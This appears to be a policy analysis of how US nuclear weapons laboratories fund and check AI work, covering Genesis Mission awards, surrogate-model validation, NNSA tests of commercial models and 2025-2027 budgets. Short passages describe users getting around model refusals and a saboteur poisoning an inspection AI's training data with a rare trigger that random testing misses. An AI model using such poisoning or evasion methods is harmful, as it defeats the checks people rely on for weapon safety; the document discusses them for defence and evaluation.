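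In emergency response, nonproliferation and forensics, NNSA would have good reason to reject a system that lacked either speed or reliability. If terrorists set off a nuclear device, naming the wrong country as the source would be far worse than naming the right one a day late. The other five NNSA challenges seem to be mainly about speed and output, although NNSA would still object if faster work made a warhead less safe.

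The small research awards fit the premise less well. Los Alamos and Sandia both say that DOE will evaluate the initial projects on whether they speed up discovery, improve predictions, help with experiments or produce new insights, so a project can apparently succeed without making anything faster. Of the 13 projects that the two laboratories lead, only three clearly mention greater speed or output in their titles or descriptions. One is meant to double the energy recovered from underground, another to map minerals in real time, and a third to speed up the development of materials for fusion reactors. At least six are mainly about better predictions, and one of Sandia's includes estimates of its own uncertainty.

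Projects still face some pressure to be quick. Those that do not win a larger award will end, and NJIT gives the application deadline as 17 December 2026, less than five months after DOE chose the winners. Speed is also a goal of several of the larger awards in October. Fermilab, a civilian laboratory, will use AI to design rugged microchips quickly, and Berkeley will lead work on an AI system that runs particle accelerators faster and more efficiently.

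The $115 million that Congress gave NNSA is more important for the weapons laboratories than any of these awards. It is more than ten times the likely value of the 13 projects, although NNSA can also spend it at its factories. Its stated purpose was to "accelerate" national security missions, so the premise holds for most of the AI money that the public can trace to the weapons programme, though not for every scientist with a Genesis grant. A researcher at Los Alamos may spend the year trying to predict more accurately when a metal will break, and DOE will accept that as success.

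### The case for speed

Gil's main argument is competition with China. In his letter, he told the laboratories that they were in a race and asked them to act with an urgency that would "feel deeply uncomfortable". *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) describes the same theme in the administration's wider case for the mission. A correct result that arrives two years after China's may be worth little if a lead in AI, fusion or quantum computing brings lasting military and economic power.

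The argument is stronger for commercial technology than for warheads. A company that is second to build a useful quantum computer may lose the market, but a country keeps its deterrent when a rival designs a new warhead first, provided its own warheads still work. The three laboratory directors continue to say that US warheads do. The race is also no basis for deciding how much checking a laboratory can safely leave out.

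Industry's pace is a more practical reason for haste. Gil pointed out that companies were building AI supercomputers costing tens of billions of dollars each, while DOE used to be impressed by machines that cost billions. Companies planned to spend more than $2 trillion on American data centres over five years. DOE can't match that spending and has to use what the companies build. An AI company might well replace its best model in the time DOE's laboratories once needed to arrange a simple CRADA.

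NNSA also has too much work and is late with some of it. The law requires it to produce 80 plutonium pits a year by 2030, and the agency conceded in 2021 that it would miss the date. If AI can remove months of revisions between the laboratories and the factories, NNSA can replace old warheads sooner, which would help surety as well as the schedule. Managers could also choose to use the time saved on drawings for more testing.

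This is a better argument for Genesis than the race with China, because it is based on a real problem in the weapons programme. The problem is less urgent than it sounds, though, because the laboratories found that plutonium ages slowly. For the pits at least, a delay of a few years would mainly affect planning and cost.

### The complaint from other scientists

DOE paid for much of the mission's first year out of existing research budgets. At the July summit Gil announced more than $250 million from DOE's budget for the awards, according to AIP. Physicists in other fields thought the money was coming out of their research funding.

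Almeida gives the figures for DOE's nuclear physics programme, which funds research on the atomic nucleus and is separate from the weapons programme. Its budget was $866 million, and more than half went to running accelerators and other facilities. Research grants had already fallen by 18 percent, to about $196 million, and physicists expected Genesis to take another 10 percent from each programme in the Office of Science. If that meant 10 percent of the whole nuclear physics budget, and DOE protected the facilities by taking it all from grants, the grants would lose about $87 million, or 44 percent. The physicists calculated that there would be no money to renew the grants expiring that year, about a third of the total.

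Almeida's employer sells its services to grant applicants, so it has an interest in alarming them. But others were worried too. After DOE announced a reorganisation in November 2025, Cho, who reports on physics for *Science*, quoted a long-time observer of the department: "We can't abandon the rest of science." *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, confirmed in July 2026 that overall federal funding for research would fall in 2027. He was speaking on the day the White House promised $5 billion for Genesis from across the government.

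If DOE cuts the groups that make measurements, it could also hurt the mission itself. Scientific AI models need measurements to learn from, and the cuts would leave them with less new data and fewer experts to notice their mistakes.

Gil discussed concerns about the rest of DOE's science budget in an interview for AIP's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). In a second interview, in November 2026, he said of Genesis itself, "We are limited by funding" (Wilkinson, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026). He said that he had been asking Congress for more money for many months, and that the shortage was why partnerships with companies were important.

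New money from Congress would ease the dispute. The companies' contributions are less help to a physicist who has lost a grant, because much of what they offer is computing time and access to AI models. Google's $40 million, for example, consists of AI tokens and cloud credits, which a university can't use to pay a graduate student.

The weapons laboratories are on both sides of this dispute. AIP reported that for 2027 the administration proposed cutting the Office of Science's climate and environmental modelling by 76 percent and redirecting the remaining work towards AI and Genesis. All three laboratories work on DOE's climate model, and if Congress agreed to the cut, their climate scientists would have a strong reason to describe their next project as AI. Some already have AI projects under Genesis, where Los Alamos leads one on oceans and ice and Sandia leads one on clouds.

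## AI surety work at the laboratories and who pays for it

Congress gave NNSA its AI money to accelerate missions, but weapons scientists also have to find out when an AI model is wrong. They do this inside the weapons programme, in tests of commercial AI models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, and in broader research on how far people can trust AI. Whether AI surety has comparable funding depends on how much of this work has a sponsor.

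### Checking AI in weapons work

According to *AI*, a Department of Energy web page on national security, NNSA uses surrogates, fast AI stand-ins for detailed simulations, partly to predict how warheads will age. DOE presents surrogates mainly as a way to speed up stockpile stewardship. It also hopes AI will help with certification and so drastically shorten the time needed to field a new weapon. An error in certification would matter more than an error in an early design.

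Livermore uses AI to gather evidence about the quality of some 3D-printed parts. The printers build these parts by laying down thin filaments, one layer at a time. A camera photographs each layer, and AI software measures the filaments and looks for small variations that could indicate a defect. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* reports that the system worked on a production-scale component too large for a conventional CT scan. Livermore also expects the system to save time and labour, so a sponsor might pay for it either for the evidence or for the savings.

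Livermore has also built AI agents that set up, run and troubleshoot programs on supercomputers, while people guide them and validate the results. This human review is hard to keep up. Suppose the agents complete 200 simulations a day and an expert needs half an hour to check one. In an eight-hour day the expert can check 16, or 8 percent. The laboratory can hire more experts, check only a sample, or make the agents wait for review, which would lose much of their speed.

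Whichever project uses the AI probably pays for such checks. That makes the work hard to count and lets a project manager who is behind schedule cut it.

### Testing a surrogate on cases it has never seen

A surrogate is most useful, and most dangerous, when engineers use it to make predictions for conditions outside its training data. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers have run a slow code 1,000 times to predict the energy of a warhead's primary, its first stage, at ages up to 30 years. They train a surrogate on the results and want to use it to predict the energy of primaries aged 40.

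They first set aside 100 of the runs at random, before training. The surrogate predicts these to within about 1 percent. This is reassuring for primaries up to 30 years old, but it is little evidence of the surrogate's accuracy for older ones, because each of the 100 runs had close neighbours of similar age in the training data.

To test how well a surrogate extrapolates, the engineers leave out every run above age 10, train a new surrogate on the rest and use it to predict results at age 20. The error is 3 percent. When they leave out every run above age 20 and predict results at age 30, the error is 6 percent. Because the error grows with age, the engineers should expect an error at age 40 well above 1 percent and quite possibly above 6 percent.

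They can also train ten surrogates on different samples of the same runs. If the predictions for a 40-year-old primary differ widely, none of the surrogates deserves much trust. Similar predictions are weaker evidence that the surrogates are reliable. If some material changes abruptly after 35 years, all ten will miss it, because their training data include no primaries that old.

The direct check is to run the slow code on new cases at age 40, chosen at random, and record the surrogate's largest error. With *n* such cases, the engineers can be 95 percent confident that the error is no larger than this in at least a proportion *p* of all cases at that age, where

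*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

Twenty runs cover 86 percent of cases, 59 cover 95 percent, and 299 cover 99 percent. The engineers then add the error to the other uncertainties about the warhead. In the earlier example of a primary with a margin of 50 units and an uncertainty of 25, another 10 units of possible error from the surrogate would lower the ratio from 2 to about 1.4.

All of this compares one program with another. If the slow code is wrong about old plutonium, the surrogate will reproduce the error, and only experiments can reveal it.

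The old nuclear tests are of limited help. They involved many different designs, and a test used to adjust a code can't serve as an independent check on it. If ten tests were similar enough to the weapon and had not been used to adjust the code, the same formula would cover only 74 percent of cases. Even that figure is too high, because the formula assumes a random sample and designers chose their tests to try out new weapons. No test included a 40-year-old primary.

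The laboratory can always run the slow code more times, but the number of old tests is fixed. This limits Sandia less than the two physics laboratories, because its engineers can still test many of their parts directly.

### Protection against sabotage

The calculations above assume that nobody is trying to deceive the engineers. NNSA has a separate programme for that threat, Nuclear Enterprise Assurance. It aims to prevent and detect subversion of the weapons and of the tools used to design, make and test them, and to limit the effects of any subversion that occurs, according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. NNSA funds the programme from Weapons Activities, as part of managing the stockpile.

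AI gives saboteurs new methods. A saboteur could add doctored images to the training data of an inspection system so that it approves parts with one particular flaw. If the pattern that triggers the mistake appears in one image in a million, a test on 3,000 random images has only about a 0.3 percent chance of including it, so the system will pass with an excellent score.

Engineers therefore have to control where the data and software come from and who can change them. They can also inspect some parts by an independent method. DOE calls its general approach "system security engineering", which means designing a system with attackers in mind instead of adding protection afterwards. DOE says this will allow "responsible adoption" of new technology, so the programme is partly a way of making new tools acceptable in weapons work.

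The laboratories will probably have more AI surety work to do. In June 2026 NNSA authorised its first cloud environment for classified nuclear data, with Amazon's cloud company as its partner, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026). Brandon Williams, NNSA's head, said that the government could "no longer set the pace" in AI and had to keep up with industry. But each new supplier gives attackers another possible way in. Partnerships with AI companies spread sensitive data across more organisations, some with weaker security than others, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

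### Testing commercial models for nuclear knowledge

NNSA also tests AI models built by others. DOE says that, through NNSA, it leads the government's evaluations of the most capable models, called frontier models, for nuclear and radiological risk. The worry is that a model might help someone design a nuclear bomb or spread radioactive material.

Such a test needs weapons specialists to choose the questions that matter and to tell correct answers from plausible wrong ones. A company cannot easily do this alone, because much of the knowledge is classified and its staff are not cleared to see it.

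Testers need to distinguish the answers a model can produce from those its safeguards allow. A developer may train a model to refuse some questions, but a clever user may get around the refusal. Developers therefore often give government testers versions with weaker safeguards or none. If such a version cannot help a bomb maker, the public version is unlikely to either. Otherwise, public safety depends on the safeguards, so testers need to try to break those too.

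NNSA was testing Anthropic's Claude models for this purpose by November 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). A month earlier, President Biden had issued a national security memorandum calling on DOE to take part in work on AI risks. Wendin Smith, then a senior NNSA official, told Axios that her agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for such evaluations.

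NNSA, the laboratories and Anthropic later developed a classifier that the company could use, an AI system that sorts worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported in August that it was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests. That figure combines missed threats and false alarms, and false alarms matter a great deal because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear physics is harmless. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would flag 10,000 of every million harmless conversations.

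NNSA pays for its assessments of AI from a budget line called Nuclear Threat Science. Congress provided $148.0 million for it in fiscal 2026, and the administration has requested $200.1 million for 2027, an increase of 35 percent, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Most of this is fairly clearly for other work, since the line supports five national laboratories and pays for computer codes, experiments with explosives and nuclear materials, assessments of foreign weapons and reactors, and ways to disable a terrorist's bomb.

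Some of the AI work also falls outside surety, because it assesses adversaries rather than testing how a model behaves, such as whether Claude will explain a bomb design. NNSA wants to know how quickly AI is improving the nuclear capabilities of America's enemies, and whether AI tools combined with public computer codes make its current secrecy rules obsolete.

DOE also plans to "develop and retain" nuclear experts who can apply their knowledge to AI. Like the laboratories' earlier outside work, this AI work gives NNSA another reason to keep specialists it might otherwise need only in emergencies.

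### Could testing become a mission with its own money?

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on government access to powerful AI models before their release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the full text in the Federal Register, names neither DOE nor NNSA, although the order would have been an obvious opportunity to give DOE a larger role.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary arrangement with developers. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. DOE could take part under a general clause about coordination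 with other agencies, but the order does not mention nuclear risk.

The Department of Commerce has a stronger claim to the rest of the testing. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is industry's main government contact for tests of commercial AI. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow for classified testing. Specialists from other agencies can take part, so the weapons laboratories may well do more nuclear-related testing of AI models, but as experts on a programme that Commerce runs.

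The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give DOE 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have to take part and, if DOE asked, hand over their code, training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A company that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

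Under the bill, DOE would test for much more than nuclear knowledge, including loss of control, deception by AI systems, threats to infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties and labour markets. The bill does not say which laboratories would do the work, and the weapons laboratories know little about labour markets. It authorises no money, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Developers would have to submit to testing, but a bad result would not by itself stop a release. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee in September 2025 and will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

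Anthropic's draft bill would create a market for testing instead. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce, and AI companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only over an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The draft does not list nuclear weapons, so it offers NNSA very little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan.

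Other organisations want the work too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June order for letting the NSA both set the standard and apply it. It proposes outside assessors from research centres that the Department of Defense sponsors, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and do not rely on AI developers for money.

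The weapons laboratories also have secure buildings and cleared staff, but their independence from developers is less clear. Google is one of the Genesis Mission's donors, and the government tests Google's models. DOE would therefore be judging a company whose help it needs. The laboratories are in a similar position when they assess warheads for the government that funds them.

Many organizations already do AI testing that requires no secrets. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes a government service for grading models in selected areas. On 3 December, Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presented a test that the company had developed with CSIS to measure how models answer questions about nuclear policy. Neither can replace people who know how a bomb works. Nobody else in the country can match the laboratories in that expertise, but it covers a small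 part of what governments want to know about AI.

### Safety habits and customers

People who work with plutonium and high explosives learn to ask what could go wrong, and they may bring this habit to AI. There is some evidence for this. In 1997, weapons scientists helped persuade managers to spend more on checking the supercomputer codes. Livermore says its AI research emphasises "trust, validation and responsible use", and it gives concrete examples. One is an AI "co-scientist" that can examine unfamiliar data, plan how to display it and build the software to do so. Researchers tried it on problems from several sciences and kept people in charge of validating the results.

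Customers have mostly asked the laboratories for work other than AI assurance. NNSA listed four main interests when it asked industry for help with Genesis, and assurance was not one of them. A Department of Energy presentation on the mission divides the laboratories' leadership among five teams, for data, infrastructure, models, scientific challenges and partnerships. None of the titles of the department's 26 challenges is about AI assurance.

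The laboratories have followed those priorities. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that it leads ten of the initial Genesis projects, more than Los Alamos or Sandia. Sandia's project on a tool that estimates its own uncertainty is useful research on trustworthy AI, but the award is small and the uncertainty estimates are only one of the tool's features.

Both views predict careful checking inside the weapons programme, where the scientists have good habits and the customer needs warheads that work. The views differ over research that no customer has ordered. The directors have some choice about funding such research, because the three laboratories spent $669 million in 2025 on projects their own scientists proposed. Five percent of that would be about $33 million a year for AI surety. A director who thought AI surety essential could start without waiting for Washington, as Sandia's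 leaders did with biology, though the work might grow just as slowly.

Scientists seem to work carefully out of habit, whoever is paying. A physicist who distrusts a surrogate model, for example, will test it before relying on it. But the amount of such work seems to depend on customers, because one physicist's caution does not create a budget line, a building or a career for the next person.

### Duty, customer and facility

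Congress established stockpile stewardship by law, and the findings of the *Department of Energy AI Act*, an unsuccessful 2024 bill, still cite that law as the programme's basis. The laboratory directors had to report on the warheads every year, the Department of Defense needed to know their condition, and each laboratory received a large machine. AI surety has some of the same support, but it is scattered.

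| Work | Legal duty | Customer | Facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI used on warheads | Indirect, through the yearly assessment | NNSA and the Department of Defense | Weapons supercomputers and test sites |
| Nuclear tests of commercial models | None in the June 2026 order | NNSA's threat programme | Classified computers shared with other work |
| General research on trustworthy AI | None | Research sponsors and the laboratories themselves | Shared supercomputers |

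The yearly assessment is the strongest of these supports. If a director's letter comes to depend on a surrogate model, someone will have to vouch for the model, and reviewers from the other laboratory will want to see the evidence. NNSA would then have to pay for the slow simulations and experiments that provide it. Demand for this work will grow as weapons scientists use more AI, but NNSA will probably treat it as part of certifying warheads, and it may not help anyone outside the weapons programme.

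A president had to answer the test-ban question, but there is no equivalent requirement behind tests of commercial models, because a company can release a model without NNSA's approval. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would come closest to creating one, but it would not provide the money for the work.

Spending on AI surety can be compared with the $115 million Congress gave NNSA to accelerate its missions, but that was a single grant, so the comparison depends on how long NNSA takes to spend it. If NNSA spends it over four years, that is about $29 million a year, and a tenth of the Nuclear Threat Science budget would equal half of that. To spend half of the full $115 million on AI surety in 2026, NNSA would have had to devote about 39 percent of Nuclear Threat Science to it, which is implausible given everything else the budget line covers.

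The premise could fail on that comparison alone. It is safer once DOE's other AI spending is included, because the laboratories are also receiving new AI supercomputers and Genesis awards. Much of NNSA's own assessment work also concerns adversaries, and nobody appears to fund AI surety on the scale of this other work. The premise probably holds, but it depends partly on how NNSA divides a budget line that is due to grow. If Congress approves the extra $52 million for 2027 and a large share goes to testing AI models for nuclear risks, that testing will have become a small but real mission, with a customer that wants to know whether the models are safe.

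## What the budgets of 2025 to 2027 show

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress for $27.44 billion for Weapons Activities in fiscal 2027, 35 percent more than Congress had provided for 2026. An increase that large in funding for the laboratories' original work would be evidence against the idea that they need AI to stay open, because their directors would have little obvious reason to look for a new mission. But a large part of the national increase would go to factories and construction, so the laboratories' own budgets are a better guide.

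### The three laboratories side by side

The figures below come from tables of planned spending at each site, which the Department of Energy (2026) published with its budget request in April. Congress has enacted the budgets for 2025 and 2026, but the 2027 figures are requests. Amounts are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. "Biology and climate" is the Office of Science's biological and environmental research programme, which pays for climate models as well as biology.

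| Laboratory and year | Total from DOE | Weapons Activities | Weapons share | ASC | Plutonium | Biology and climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos 2025 | 4,986 | 4,124 | 82.7% | 274 | 1,464 | 40 |
| Los Alamos 2026 | 5,125 | 4,336 | 84.6% | 308 | 1,272 | 39 |
| Los Alamos 2027 | 6,754 | 6,033 | 89.3% | 214 | 2,334 | 4 |
| Livermore 2025 | 2,815 | 2,405 | 85.4% | 297 | 83 | 33 |
| Livermore 2026 | 2,646 | 2,295 | 86.7% | 238 | 80 | 29 |
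| Livermore 2027 | 3,204 | 2,837 | 88.6% | 233 | 167 | 6 |
| Sandia 2025 | 3,564 | 3,001 | 84.2% | 252 | none | 16 |
| Sandia 2026 | 3,205 | 2,699 | 84.2% | 213 | none | 17 |
| Sandia 2027 | 3,976 | 3,496 | 87.9% | 241 | none | 3 |

Under the request, the three laboratories would receive $13.9 billion from DOE in 2027, about $3 billion more than in 2026. Funding from Weapons Activities would rise by more than that, while DOE's other spending at the laboratories would fall slightly, to $1.57 billion. That other spending was $1.84 billion in 2025, so DOE's funding of the laboratories is becoming less diversified.

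Between 2025 and 2026, the year before the request, DOE's regular funding fell by 10 percent at Sandia and 6 percent at Livermore, although funding for Weapons Activities grew by nearly 6 percent nationally.

### Money missing from the tables

The tables cover only DOE's own money and leave out work for others. Nuclear Watch New Mexico estimates that such work at Los Alamos will come to about $225 million in 2027. Including it would lower the weapons share there only from 89 to 86 percent.

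At Sandia the same group expects about $1.6 billion of outside work, which changes the picture considerably.

Weapons share of DOE money: 3,496 ÷ 3,976 = 88%

Weapons share of all money: 3,496 ÷ (3,976 + 1,600) = 63%

ASC's share of Sandia's budget also drops, from 6 to about 4 percent. Outside customers would pay Sandia more than six times as much as the weapons computing programme. This outside work is nearly half the size of Sandia's weapons work, so the lab is less dependent on warheads than it looks in DOE's tables alone, where it appears almost as dependent as Los Alamos. Outside work made up about 29 percent of Sandia's budget in 2025, which puts the weapons share at roughly 60 percent. The weapons share is therefore rising at Sandia too, but from a much lower level.

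The tables also seem to omit the extra $3.885 billion that Congress gave NNSA in the tax and spending law of July 2025. All of it was for Weapons Activities, and NNSA can spend it until 2029. The Department of Energy plans to use some of it in 2027 for the W80-5, a warhead for a sea-launched cruise missile, but the tables list nothing for the W80-5 at Livermore or Los Alamos in 2026 or 2027.

If the whole sum counts as 2026 money, NNSA had $24.26 billion for Weapons Activities that year, and the 2027 request is 13 percent higher, the low end of the range. According to the Congressional Research Service, NNSA expected to commit "most of" the extra money in 2026, so some will be left for later. If NNSA committed $3 billion of it in 2026 and the rest in 2027, the increase would be 21 percent.

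NNSA does not expect such growth to continue. It projects that its total request will rise from $32.8 billion in 2027 to $35.5 billion in 2031, or about 2 percent a year, which ordinary inflation could cancel out. A director planning to hire people for a whole career faces one large increase followed by several nearly flat years.

### Plutonium and construction

At Los Alamos, spending on plutonium modernisation would grow from $1.27 billion in 2026 to $2.33 billion in 2027. This growth accounts for nearly two-thirds of the laboratory's total increase, and would raise plutonium's share of DOE spending there from 25 to 35 percent. Pit production itself would receive $1.40 billion, and its main construction project $812 million.

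The jump is probably smaller than it looks. Congress included $750 million in the 2025 law for the programme that makes plutonium pits and explosives, and some of that must have gone to Los Alamos. But plans for pit production are clearly growing. A House bill would raise the goal from 80 pits a year to at least 180 by 2050. DOE is building a second pit plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, where plutonium spending would nearly double to $2.24 billion.

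A pit factory needs machinists, radiation technicians, guards and builders, so most of this money will not support the people who work on AI. But DOE's spending at Los Alamos on everything except plutonium would still grow by 15 percent.

Livermore has no pit factory, and the largest item in its weapons budget is fusion research, mainly on its giant laser, at $579 million. That is about two and a half times what the lab would receive from ASC, and it includes $84 million to upgrade the laser. At Sandia, three construction projects account for almost a third of the increase: a plant for weapon power sources such as batteries, a facility for testing parts against radiation, and new equipment for making microchips.

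NNSA also has plenty of design work. It is running seven warhead modernisation programmes. Spending at Los Alamos on one of them, the W93, would rise from $197 million in 2025 to $478 million in 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to authorise up to two more new or modified weapons.

### Looking for the AI money

DOE's laboratory tables have no line for AI at any of the three weapons laboratories. The easiest AI funding to identify is NNSA's $115 million from the 2025 law, one of six items in the law that Congress described as money to "accelerate" something.

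| Purpose | $ million |
|---|---|
| Construction of NNSA facilities | 1,000 |
| Production for the first stage of warheads, including pits | 750 |
| Production for the second stage | 750 |
| Warhead for a sea-launched cruise missile | 400 |
| Uranium centrifuges | 120 |
| AI for national security missions | 115 |

AI received less than 4 percent of the $3.1 billion in this table. Congress clearly wanted the weapons programme to move faster, but spent most of the money on buildings and factory equipment.

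The request for 2027 has a similar pattern. NNSA has a new programme, Rapid and Advanced Capabilities, to design, prototype and test weapon systems quickly. Its budget at the three laboratories would almost quadruple, from $77 million in 2026 to $298 million. The laboratories may well use AI for some of the work, but NNSA is paying them to produce working prototypes on a short schedule, by whatever method.

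Most of the new money is for production, but spending on confidence in warheads would also grow. NNSA's line for assessment science, in the part of the budget that pays for subcritical experiments and research on ageing plutonium, would rise by 20 percent at the three laboratories to $953 million, more than three times the budget for rapid prototypes. Nuclear Enterprise Assurance, the programme against sabotage, would reach $65 million there, about double its 2025 level. Both lines could pay for checking AI models that weapons scientists use, though neither is an AI surety programme.

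The administration made its largest AI request outside the weapons programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), it asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee the Genesis Mission. That is more than ten times NNSA's AI grant. The money would come from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law. DOE's tables list no funding from the office for the weapons laboratories, although the laboratories could still receive some later through competitions or joint projects, as they did with the first Genesis awards.

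By contrast, the three laboratories' funding from ASC, DOE's weapons computing programme, would fall 16 percent, from $824 million in 2025 to $688 million in 2027. Los Alamos's ASC funding would drop by $94 million in a single year. If NNSA wanted AI to become the laboratories' next great mission, ASC would be an obvious place to put the money, since it already pays for their supercomputers and the people who write weapons codes.

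### The proposed climate cuts

Climate scientists at the laboratories have much more to worry about than weapons designers do. The administration proposed cutting DOE's biological and environmental research by 54 percent, from $854 million to $396 million. At the three weapons laboratories the cut would be 85 percent, from $86 million to $13 million. The administration requested no money for research on the atmosphere and environmental systems, or for the Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility, whose observations scientists use to study clouds and climate.

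DOE's civilian computing research programme would increase its spending at the three laboratories from $22 million to $38 million. Even if all the extra $16 million went to AI, it would replace less than a quarter of the $73 million the laboratories would lose in biology and climate. Climate scientists who turned to AI would find little money for it in these budget lines.

Biology and climate accounted for less than 1 percent of DOE's spending at the three laboratories in 2026. Losing nearly all of that money could end careers and damage the climate model E3SM without threatening the survival of any laboratory. If the survival incentive is pushing people towards AI in 2027, it is probably affecting research groups more than laboratory directors.

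The cut may not happen. Congress refused to make the same eliminations for 2026, and the House Appropriations Committee has proposed $800 million for the programme in 2027. Its bill would give the whole Office of Science $8.5 billion, $1.4 billion more than the administration wanted, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats.

### What Congress has done with the request

In June 2026 the House armed services committee approved $27.59 billion for Weapons Activities, slightly more than the request, and the Senate armed services committee approved $27.02 billion, slightly less. Their bills authorise spending but do not provide the money. The Senate committee proposed less than requested for plutonium modernisation and assessment science, and more for the upgrade of Livermore's laser.

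On 20 May the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 25 for a bill that would give NNSA almost $6 billion less than it requested, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Pass Energy And Water Bill With Less NNSA Funds*. Weapons Activities would receive $22.07 billion, 20 percent below the request. That is 8 percent above the regular budget for 2026, but 9 percent below that year's total including the extra money from the 2025 law.

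The committee pointed to limited resources and to $2.61 billion that NNSA had not yet committed. Funding NNSA's request in full would also have left too little for other defence programmes. The House Appropriations Committee's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) included $35 billion for defence programmes. NNSA's request would have used 94 percent of that and left about $2 billion for everything else in the category, including the cleanup of old weapons sites, which costs several times that amount.

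If the committee's cut fell evenly on every site, the three weapons laboratories would get about $9.9 billion from Weapons Activities, 7 percent more than in 2026. It would probably not fall evenly, because the committee spared the programme that maintains and modernises warheads and cut many others. Research and construction would therefore probably fare worse than under an even cut.

The committee also proposed $2.08 billion for defence nuclear nonproliferation, 12 percent less than in 2026. This account pays for NNSA's assessments of commercial AI models, so the large increase the administration wanted for that budget line looks doubtful.

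The House committee did not include the $1.2 billion transfer for AI and quantum computing. It told NNSA to build on the success of the Exascale Computing Initiative, the wider effort that included the Exascale Computing Project, by bringing industry, universities and government together to support the Genesis Mission. More unusually, it encouraged NNSA to help makers of commercial AI hardware use what the national laboratories know about tamper-resistant systems and making sure hardware is sound. This help would be AI surety work, and Sandia has worked on similar problems since it developed coded locks for nuclear weapons. The committee suggested cooperative research agreements and competitions as ways to do the work, but its encouragement does not oblige NNSA to spend anything on it.

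The Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a briefing on the use of AI in weapons design and stockpile stewardship. It also praised Genesis and hoped the mission would "accelerate security improvements". The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own energy and water bill on 12 November, when Congress had still not finished the budget for the fiscal year that began in October.

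Since then the laboratories have been working under a stopgap law that funds agencies at 2026 levels until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). For Weapons Activities, the 2026 level is about three-quarters of what the administration wants, so the increase that seems to make new missions unnecessary is still mostly a proposal.

### Do the laboratories need another reason to exist?

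Los Alamos doesn't need a new mission at present. It has a warhead to design and a factory to expand, and even the House appropriators, who made the deepest cut to the request, would raise the regular weapons budget. Livermore's position is nearly as strong, although it depends more on research and on one very expensive laser. Sandia still needs its outside customers, as it has for decades, but few of them would leave if it did no AI work.

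It is quite possible that AI spending is large but scattered through other budget lines. The three laboratories would receive $3.2 billion in 2027 for weapons research, technology and engineering, which includes ASC. Five percent of that would be $160 million, more than the entire fall in ASC since 2025, so the decline in ASC is poor evidence that the laboratories are doing less AI. But AI money in weapons lines would not support the premise, because it would mean that AI was being funded as part of the weapons mission rather than as a second mission the laboratories could rely on.

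The fall in ASC may also reflect the timing of computer purchases, since a laboratory does not buy a large machine every year. Livermore's ASC budget peaked in 2025, soon after El Capitan arrived, and Los Alamos's peaked in 2026, when the laboratory was preparing for Mission. Purchases may not explain the whole fall, though. In ASCI's first decade, only about 15 percent of the money went on computers. At that share, the three laboratories would have spent about $124 million on them in 2025, so stopping every purchase would not quite account for the $136 million fall. The 15 percent figure is two decades old and today's machines are very expensive, so this is only weak evidence that some of the cut would affect staff or software.

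Research staff have more reason to feel insecure than one would guess from the totals. DOE's request would increase funding at the three laboratories by 89 percent for production modernisation and by 20 percent for weapons research, technology and engineering, or 16 percent without the large construction projects. The research increase is good by most standards, but the House committee could remove most or all of it. Office of Science funding at the three laboratories would fall by 37 percent, from $197 million to $125 million. The administration also wants to end NNSA's $100 million line for academic programmes, which supports university research and helps train future recruits.

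The laboratories' share of Weapons Activities has also been falling. It was 49 percent in 2025 and would be 45 percent in 2027, even with the plutonium work at Los Alamos. Sandia's regular budget has just fallen by a tenth, and a physicist there might doubt that the weapons programme has become a secure employer. Learning AI could seem sensible to that physicist, whatever the director thinks.

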